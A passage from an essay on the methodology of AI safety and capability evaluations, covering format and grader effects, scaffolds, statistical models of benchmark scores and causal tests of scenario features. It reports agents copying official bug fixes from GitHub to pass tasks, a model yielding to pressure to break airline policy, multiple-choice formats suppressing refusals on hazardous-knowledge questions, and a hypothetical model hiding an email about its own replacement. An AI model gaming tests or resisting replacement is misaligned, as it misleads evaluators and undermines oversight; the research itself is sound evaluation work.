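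The format also changed which model came first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple choice, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% with open questions.

These differences can't tell us that models behave more safely in free text, because the two versions also had different graders. A program read the letter from each multiple-choice answer and compared it with a key. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open answers against a rubric for each benchmark. If A(f) is a model's answer in format f, and g is the rule that turns an answer into a score, the table's last column estimates

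E[g₁(A(open))] − E[g₀(A(choice))].

Switching between the formats also changes the scoring rule, so the configuration and the estimator change together. A lenient judge would produce a positive gap even if the models gave equivalent answers in both formats. A language model rechecked 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but blind grading by people would be a much better check. For now, the gaps of 5 to 20 points are the effect of changing the whole protocol. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoided comparing numbers across papers whose protocols differed enough to change the estimand, which seems wise given these gaps.

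### Dangerous knowledge without refusals

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied format effects on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the answer options, reworded the questions where necessary, and gave both versions to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models refused many of the open questions, Llama far more often than Qwen, but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open form as on questions they never refused.

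The researchers then looked inside the models for the cause. With open questions, the probability that Llama would begin a refusal rose gradually from about the 11th layer. With multiple choice, it stayed near zero, and the model chose a letter between the 15th and 18th layers. Switching off ten of the components that promote answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random components from the same layers had almost no effect. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, although the effect was modest in Llama and weaker in Qwen.

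Whether the missing refusals are a problem depends on what the evaluation is meant to estimate. In a capability evaluation, a format that avoids refusals removes some of the elicitation work. But the resulting score is nearly useless for estimating what the released model would tell an ordinary user.

### What the grader does to the score

Scoring rules can also mislead when the format stays fixed. In an earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras identified refusals of XSTest and OR-Bench requests with a program that searched for typical phrases, although the registered plan called for a language-model judge. The two methods agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The phrase search would have made four of five exploratory findings spurious, reversed or overstated. One apparent change in how DeepSeek handled borderline requests went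 from −14.2 points to +3.6. The estimated share of intermediate calls that leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

A smaller bug produced a convincing error in a side experiment comparing several commercial agent frameworks. The scoring program accepted any capital letter standing alone as the model's answer, so when a reply began "I can determine that", it recorded the answer as I. The scores of a framework that produced long replies and one that produced single letters differed by 48 points, and fixing the bug cut the gap to 15. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw replies, since no statistical check had caught it.

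Unreadable answers are another intercurrent event. Under one scaffold, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers contained no recognisable choice. The scaffold's estimated effect on Opus is −14.7 points if those answers are counted as unsafe and −10.7 points if they are dropped.

Much of the sensitivity to prompt format described in older papers now looks like an effect of grading too. Those papers reported that trivial changes, such as numbering the options instead of lettering them, could change the ranking of a whole set of models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reran such comparisons with seven models and twelve prompt templates. Under the usual automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When a language model instead judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation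 across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

Judge models can also be sensitive to how their instructions are worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one small judge model preferred the same answer under two equivalent wordings on only eight of ten questions, and another small model did so on seven, though ten questions are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

### Three scaffolds, one large drop

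Gringras chose simple versions of three common scaffolds:

- In *ReAct*, the model alternates between reasoning, using a tool and reading the result, for up to five rounds. Its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt, and it used one in about a quarter of runs.
- In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
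- In *map-reduce*, the model splits the question into smaller ones, and separate calls (the workers) each answer one without seeing the rest. A final call gets the original question and the workers' answers, and makes the choice.

Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% in map-reduce. Under the 2-point rule, the ReAct and multi-agent scores count as equivalent to the direct score. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

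The averages hide a good deal of movement on individual benchmarks, shown here in points relative to direct prompting.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The multi-agent scaffold passes the equivalence test against direct prompting only because its large loss on BBQ nearly cancels its gains on other benchmarks. With a larger share of BBQ items, it would have failed.

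On BBQ, accuracy with the critic fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that contain the answer and rose slightly on those that don't. The critic's instructions were to look for bias, among other faults, and the models probably answered "cannot be determined" even when the passage stated who did what. The benchmark counts such answers as failures, but they reflect excessive caution rather than prejudice.

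A follow-up with 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items supports this reading. Gringras kept every chain at four calls and varied only how strictly the instructions asked for a review, so differences between the chains come from the wording. The mildest instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The strictest instructions to check for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, while the strictest instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six. An evaluator can therefore report the effect of a particular critic with a particular prompt, but not of critics in general.

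### Where the answer options went

Most of the score loss under map-reduce came on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so Gringras traced what each call received. Of 150 inputs to the splitting step, 75 contained answer options. Options appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers were therefore almost always answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options they had not seen.

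Two comparisons suggest that the loss of content matters more than the extra steps. Asking the models to reason at length, without splitting the question, changed their accuracy on 200 items by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points on the same items. In the format experiment, a scaffold whose three workers each saw the whole question produced as many safe or correct multiple-choice answers as direct prompting did, 772 out of 1,100.

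In the most direct test, Gringras put the answer options back into every worker's prompt, with a note to take them into account, and ran five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe or correct.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
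| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

So for four of the models, question format accounts for a substantial part of the scaffold effect. The percentages are rough, and GPT-5.2's could be anywhere from 4% to 67%. The note also changed the workers' instructions, so we can't attribute the whole recovery to the options. Any remaining loss may have several causes.

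Losing the options is a *mediator*, one of the steps by which this scaffold affects the score, so it doesn't confound the comparison. The drop of 7.3 points is a sound estimate of the scaffold's effect on these models' scores on these benchmarks. But a company's customers rarely send multiple-choice questions, so in deployment there may be no options to lose. A careless split could still drop the conditions and warnings that customers do send. To estimate that effect, an evaluator would need to test requests like the customers' own and check which parts reach the workers.

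### When an average is nearly zero

On sycophancy, map-reduce seems harmless, with a change of only 0.4 points in the overall rate of non-sycophantic answers. The five models with usable data reacted very differently:

| Model | Direct, % | Map-reduce, % | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
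| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |

This is effect modification strong enough to reverse the sign. The average is correct for this group of models, but a company that used it to predict Opus's behaviour would miss a fall of nearly 17 points. Choosing map-reduce for Opus because it helped Llama would make Opus considerably worse.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions the models wrote when splitting up each item. Opus included the user's politics, values or opinions in these questions for 50% of items, and Llama did so for 26%. Answers to those items were also more sycophantic, which fits the idea that splitting a question helps only if the smaller questions omit the user's views. But the models may have included the views more often on items where those views would have influenced the answer more anyway. An experiment that added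 or removed the views at random could separate the two explanations.

### Can one number rank the models?

A company might still want a single safety score per model, averaged over benchmarks and scaffolds. Gringras estimated how reliable such a score would be with a *generalizability coefficient*,

G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₑ).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models that would remain under any choice of benchmarks and scaffolds, and σ²ₑ is the variance due to the particular ones used in the study. If G is 1, a new set of tests would rank the models in the same order, and if G is 0, the current ranking would not help predict the new one.

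The estimate is 0.251, which would mean that only about a quarter of the variation in the models' average scores reflects lasting differences between them. However, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, or from worthless to very good, mainly because only five models had complete data. The estimate is also unstable, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falling to 0 when Gringras restored the excluded runs. The result does not prove that composite scores are unreliable, but the study provides no good evidence that they are reliable, which is reason enough not to base a release decision on one.

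The choice of scaffold can change a score substantially, even though it explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds' opposite effects cancel in this calculation, and the benchmark figure reflects differences in difficulty. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, for example, varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

The study has other limits. Its benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, which are proxies for safety, and none tests hacking, weapons knowledge or scheming. Gringras added the format experiment later, but fixed its design before collecting the data. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so the software's prompts and parsing rules may happen to suit Opus. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect shrinks from −7.3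 to −5.6 points but remains clear. Only a replication with software built using another model could rule out subtler advantages.

### Scaffolds for coding agents

None of Gringras's main scaffolds let a model edit files or run programs. Researchers have compared scaffolds that do, usually called harnesses, on programming benchmarks and found some large gaps in scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's product. A team that used the lower score to estimate the model's capability would underestimate it by about 10 points.

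Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked how much of such a gap would appear between two runs of the same scaffold. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and repeated some of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same one. With so few tasks, the comparison would miss a true difference of a dozen points about half the time.

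No scaffold was consistently best, but a few combinations of model and scaffold stood out. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 70.1% in OpenCode. OpenCode does not continue a reply that hits the output limit, and Qwen's replies often hit that limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

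On average, the choice of model affects scores far more than the choice of scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. But the analysis assumes that each scaffold has the same effect on every model, so it can't detect a scaffold that helps one model and hinders another. To estimate capability, evaluators should therefore look for the best scaffold for each model separately.

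### Reading what the agent did

A score alone doesn't show whether an output limit cut an agent off. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should routinely examine the record of what an agent saw, did and submitted. They sort the problems these records reveal into threats to internal validity, to external validity and to the detection of unsafe actions. They use "internal validity" to mean that the score reflects the agent's capability, a broader definition than usual that includes construct validity.

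They note that the same fault can fall under either of the first two headings. Suppose a token limit stops an agent halfway through a hacking task. If the benchmark is meant to measure the agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, the limit makes the score too low, which is a problem of internal validity. If it is meant to measure this model with this scaffold and budget, the score is accurate, and the limit matters only when someone applies the result to an attacker with more money.

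Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce raised performance on a hacking evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked. Agents had been failing because ordinary software was missing, but a reader of the score would have blamed their hacking skills.

Evaluators can also use logs to find scores that are too high. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of trials with the DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the official bug fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

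The second case is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under an airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the official answer broke the airline's policy, and in others the database was wrong or the customer's instructions were ambiguous. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

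The 40% score covers only the 25 sound tasks, which is too narrow a basis for Kirgis and colleagues' conclusion that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability. The agents almost never completed a faulty task five times running, so removing those tasks left nearly the same number of successes spread over half as many tasks. Finding out how the agents would have scored on the other 25 without the faults would require repairing those tasks and running them again. The search for errors also began with tasks that almost every agent had failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them.

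In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy, for example by granting a forbidden refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates, but in the same logs GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, a difference that no corrected score would have shown.

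## Which tasks does a result speak for?

When a team reports that a model solved 20% of 60 hacking tasks, most readers take the figure to cover more than those 60 tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 800-3, separate two quantities that such a figure could estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is the expected success rate on the benchmark's own questions. *Generalized accuracy* is the expected rate over the wider population of similar questions. If qᵢ is the model's chance of solving task i, the two are

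(1/n) Σ qᵢ and E[qᵢ],

where the sum covers the n tasks in the benchmark and E averages over the population.

The average score estimates both, but only generalized accuracy carries the extra uncertainty of which tasks the benchmark happens to include. If the team runs each task k times, the variance of the average score is W/(nk) when the target is benchmark accuracy, and

B/n + W/(nk)

when the target is generalized accuracy. W is the average variance between runs of the same task, and B is the variance of qᵢ between tasks.

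Suppose the model solves 10 of the 60 tasks 90% of the time and the other 50 tasks 6% of the time, for an average of 20%. The table shows the 95% margins in percentage points.

| Runs per task | These 60 tasks | All similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.3 | ±10.1 |
| 5 | ±2.8 | ±8.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±7.9 |

Extra runs of the same tasks soon stop improving the estimate for the wider population of tasks, and only adding tasks reduces the remaining uncertainty. Evaluators usually calculate the margin of error from the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that this method is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide margins for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

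Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*, which other fields have long used. In a simple version, the log-odds that model m solves question i are

αₘ + uᵢ,

where αₘ is the model's ability and uᵢ is the question's easiness, which the analyst treats as a random draw from a bell curve. Keller and colleagues applied the approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, at the price of more assumptions, some of which the data can check.

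It also estimates how hard each question is and how consistently models answer it. Some of the models averaged about 83% both on reading small tables and on spotting logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were less consistent on the fallacy task, while their results varied more between questions on the table task. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore add runs to the fallacy task and questions to the table task.

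### Reweighting the tasks

These margins don't account for differences between the benchmark's tasks and the tasks a reader cares about. If the two sets differ only in their mix of task types, reweighting the results can correct for it. In an invented example, model A solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and model B solves 70% and 40%.

| Mix of tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
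| 80% easy, 20% hard | 76% | 64% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 34% | 46% |

A leads by 12 points on the first mix and B leads by 12 on the second, although neither model has changed. This is effect modification, as in Binette and Reiter's comparison of Llama and Mistral. To predict the average in a target population, the evaluator multiplies the success rate in each group of tasks, z, by that group's share of the target, P*(z), and adds up the results:

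E*[Y(c)] = Σ E[Y(c) | z] P*(z).

Statisticians call this *standardisation*. It requires test results from every group of tasks in the target, so a benchmark with no week-long tasks can't be reweighted to match a target that includes them. The estimate is also imprecise when a group has few test tasks. With 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, the margin of error on B's reweighted 46% is about ±17 points, compared with about ±9 if the benchmark had the same mix as the target.

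The mix of tasks matters as much in real benchmarks as in invented examples. The *Messier* (2026) dataset pools 11,891 tasks from 30 agent benchmarks, and the best agents do far worse on its enterprise workflows than on its programming tasks.

Choosing how to group the tasks is harder than computing the weighted sum. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Keller and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how difficult the questions were for language models. Reweighting by those labels would therefore correct for very little.

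### When a result carries over

Demographers have used standardisation for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked when it gives the right answer. Suppose researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. Reweighting the results by age works if people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Similarly, reweighting a hacking test's results by task group works if tasks in the same group have the same average success rate in the test and in the target, and nothing else that affects success differs.

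This condition is easier to believe for some groupings than for others. Suppose the researchers had recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills vary with age but don't affect the outcome. If the New Yorkers score higher because they are older, the researchers need to adjust for the age difference. If they are the same age and learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result already applies, and reweighting would make it wrong. Without ages, the researchers can't tell from their data which case they are in.

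Grouping tasks by how long they take a person can put tasks that need different skills in the same group. A puzzle might take an expert four hours because it requires a clever idea, while a task on a company's network might take four hours because the expert has to read documentation and wait for scans. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so its success rate on four-hour puzzles may not predict its success rate on four-hour network tasks.

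A different formula applies when the treatment changes the grouping variable, as a drug changes cholesterol or a scaffold changes how many tool calls an agent makes. Each level of the variable must then be weighted by how often it occurs in the target under that treatment. This works only if the settings differ in how the treatment changes the variable and not in some hidden common cause.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent this with *selection diagrams*, causal graphs that mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Unmarked mechanisms are assumed to be the same. If a hacking test and a real network differ only in how many hard targets they contain, only difficulty is marked, and reweighting the test results by difficulty is enough. If the real network also has a security team that reacts to the agent, the outcome is marked too. Reweighting by difficulty can't correct for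 that difference, so the evaluator needs a test that includes defenders.

They also complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing the ways a result might fail to generalise looks prudent, while stating the conditions under which it would generalise invites criticism. The complaint also applies to evaluation reports, where one sentence on what would have to be true for the 20% to hold elsewhere would help readers more than a paragraph of limitations.

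### How evaluators choose dangerous tasks

Security specialists call tasks like those in the hacking example *capture-the-flag* puzzles. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of security agents, says researchers use them because a program can check the answer, every agent can get the identical puzzle, and researchers can alter one detail while the rest stays fixed. But the puzzles are not taken from systems in use. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), which describes an AI agent in a contest on industrial control systems, adds that contestants know a solution exists. People who defend real systems have to deal with false alarms and attackers who adapt.

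Four practical criteria decide which tasks get into a suite like this, and each can bias the score.

*Automatic grading* favours tasks with a clear goal. Developers also train models heavily on work that a program can check, so results on such tasks probably overstate what models can do on other tasks. Automatic grading can also understate ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that tests that come with a real software change can be too strict, because they were written to check that change rather than every correct solution.

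*Short duration* keeps costs down, but models can do worse on longer tasks. If a model had a constant chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work, 80% success on one-hour tasks would mean about 17% on eight-hour tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) used Cybench puzzles as a proxy for help to human attackers. Agents solved the easy and medium puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning. Short tasks also require little background, so METR compares its time horizons with what a new hire or outside contractor could do, rather than someone who knows the project.

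An evaluation also has to be *safe to run*. A practice network usually has no defenders or police, which makes attacks easier than in reality. But evaluators can't let an agent trick real employees into giving up their passwords, so the test may leave out the easiest way to break in.

Evaluators want tasks that models have not yet solved, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 tasks, 30 of them in common. If the builders discard every task A solved, 50 tasks remain, of which A solves none and B solves 20. B now seems far better, but only because the tasks were filtered by A's results. This selection also lowers the average score of any model with strengths similar to A's, so the test can understate the danger it is meant to warn of.

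Builders face this choice repeatedly because suites become saturated as agents improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its expanded suite as nearly saturated and says it needs longer tasks. But replacing the tasks changes the population, so old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) suggests using a finer score on the same tasks where possible. On ALE-Bench, whose tasks produce a contest score, the ten best agents tie when graders record only whether a run beat the median human, but the contest scores still separate them.

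### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much automatic grading differs from review by project maintainers. SWE-bench Verified counts a software fix as successful if it passes the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models as they would real contributions, and to decide whether to accept them. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

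The reviewers also judged 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this generous adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the models' fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were poorly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

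The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise, so METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap is out of date. METR found weak signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than the automatic score, but this result depended on which models it included.

METR kept the tasks fixed and changed only the standard of success, so reweighting the tasks would not remove the gap. It would also be a mistake to subtract 24 points from a hacking score, because an attacker cares only whether an exploit works, not whether it is well written. For dangerous tasks, the real-world complications that matter are more likely to come from defenders, missing information and the length of the operation.

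A comparison on newer models also changes the tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met those standards, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but the results show that a model can lead an index of benchmarks and still not meet an employer's standards for its staff.

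### How benchmark builders sample

NIST's generalized accuracy treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from some population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks cited in *The Benchmark Trap*, suggests that builders seldom get their questions this way. The review started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

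One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering what it set out to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions. A second person sorted the answers into categories. For a random 46 papers, two people did the whole review, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The counts are therefore approximate:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
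|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Uses random sampling, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Another 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, to show how this can mislead. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how the model handles large numbers.

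The review makes eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define the phenomenon, measure only that, and sample items that represent the whole range of tasks. They should explain the weaknesses of any old data they reuse and check whether models saw the items in training. They should also use statistics when comparing models, study the errors, and argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what it claims to. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies publish themselves, including many dangerous capability evaluations.

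### Do several benchmarks measure one thing?

An evaluator could try to widen the population by averaging several benchmarks. The average has a simple meaning only if they measure the same property, and *latent factor models* can test this. In the simplest one, model m's score on benchmark b is

xₘᵦ = λᵦ fₘ + eₘᵦ,

where fₘ is one hidden property of the model, λᵦ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e is whatever else affects the score. If this is right, benchmarks correlate across models only because they share f. Correlations that remain after the analyst has accounted for f are evidence of a second property.

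A good fit doesn't show what f is. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that larger language models do better at nearly everything, so the main factor is often a proxy for size. Kearns's statistical model treats size as a cause of the capabilities, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws.

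The largest such study on safety is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors work at AISI. The study collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. For each benchmark, it estimated each language model's ability, θ, using the item response model already described for exams. It then applied factor analysis to the eight θ values of the 134 language models with complete data, to find how many hidden properties the benchmarks share.

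One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three:

- *Refusal strictness.* HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- *Truthfulness.* TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer share a factor that is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01).
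- *Contextual harm.* AdvBench and Health-ORSC share a third factor, which correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusals. A model that refused everything would get close to full marks on those five and so average at least 60% overall, despite being useless.

The third factor is the least certain. One standard test for the number of factors supports only two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between two and three. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for set phrases, so the factor might reflect a shared scoring method as much as a shared kind of harm. Rescoring both with a judge model would help to settle this.

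Even a single benchmark may measure several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench items. A statistical model with separate factors for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text predicted a hidden fifth of the answers better than any one-factor model. Two systems with the same HarmBench score can therefore differ in which requests they refuse. Three other datasets that might have measured refusal were uninformative because the models passed 92% to 94% of their items on average.

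Item response models also make testing cheaper by reducing the number of questions needed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks from about ten questions, choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers. But the short test shares any gaps in the full benchmark's coverage, so the money saved is better spent on testing other kinds of tasks.

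### Can anyone list the dangerous tasks?

All of this assumes a target population, and critics can fairly object that dangerous tasks have none. Nobody has a list of the attacks people might attempt with a model, and attackers keep inventing new ones. Even a complete list would have no fixed shares to put into the standardisation formula, because attackers pick whatever works. NIST's definition refers to "similar questions", which doesn't solve the problem because evaluators still have to decide what counts as similar.

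Even a partial population of tasks, if stated in advance, limits the claims a result can support. An evaluator might define the population as attacks on web applications and Linux servers that take an expert up to ten hours, with no active defender. A score then supports claims about those attacks, and readers can see that it doesn't cover phishing or a month-long campaign. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to 22 agent benchmarks. It states the models, scaffolds and kinds of task over which a ranking is meant to hold, and notes that this doesn't make the benchmarks representative of all real uses.

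Stating the population also shows where more testing would help. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the benchmarks cover few scaffolds. If the aim is to rank models across varied agentic work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

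Results on part of a task population can sometimes bound the success rate on the whole. If the declared attacks make up 70% of those that people will attempt, and the model succeeds at 20% of them, its overall success rate must lie between 14%, if it fails at all the others, and 44%, if it succeeds at all of them. But someone has to estimate the 70%, and an average matters little to an attacker who needs only one method that works.

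The reply therefore works as a rule about claims, but it provides no assurance about attacks outside the declared population. A company could also abuse it by declaring only the kinds of attack at which its model fails. People outside the company should help decide what the population includes.

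## Which feature of a scenario caused the behaviour?

Suppose evaluators write a story in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The system prompt tells the model to keep a project going at all costs. The model reads that managers plan to replace it, and it hides the email recommending this from the chief executive. It may have hidden the email because it has a goal of its own, such as staying in use. It may be following the instruction about the project, or be unsure whether that instruction outranks the managers' plan. It may also be playing the role of a rebellious machine because the story seems to call for one.

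These explanations predict different behaviour in other situations. A model that hides such emails to stay in use might do so even if nobody had given it a project, whereas clearer instructions would fix a model that was only confused. UK AISI similarly notes that a model that deletes important material may have misunderstood its task or received conflicting instructions. Evaluators can't tell which explanation is right from the rate of hidden emails alone, however precisely they measure it. They have to change the scenario and see whether the behaviour changes too.

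### One change at a time, or all combinations

Let Y(t, g) be 1 if the model hides the email, where t is 1 if the story includes the threat of replacement and g is 1 if the prompt includes the goal. Suppose these are the average rates:

| | No goal in the prompt | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 1% | 3% |
| Threat | 2% | 40% |

Evaluators who start with the full story and remove one feature will see the rate fall by 37 points without the threat, or by 38 without the goal. If they start with the plain story and add one feature, the rate will rise by only 1 or 2 points. Both results are correct, because each feature matters mainly when the other is present. A *factorial design* tests every combination, so it can also measure this interaction:

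E[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)] = 40 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 36 points.

A feature's effect can also be hidden until stronger causes are removed. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar whose main client used its product for mass surveillance. Kimi disclosed the surveillance to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, and also removing several other possible motives cut it to about 3%. Moving the company to Sweden made no difference in the original story, but it reduced disclosure once several stronger motives were gone. An evaluator who changed only one feature of the original story at a time would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

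Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied 12 features whose possible values allow more than seven million combinations. They drew each feature's value at random for every run, independently of the others. Threats were then no more common in runs with a goal than in runs without one, so neither feature could confound the other's effect. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 settings and modelled the log-odds of misbehaviour as

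b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

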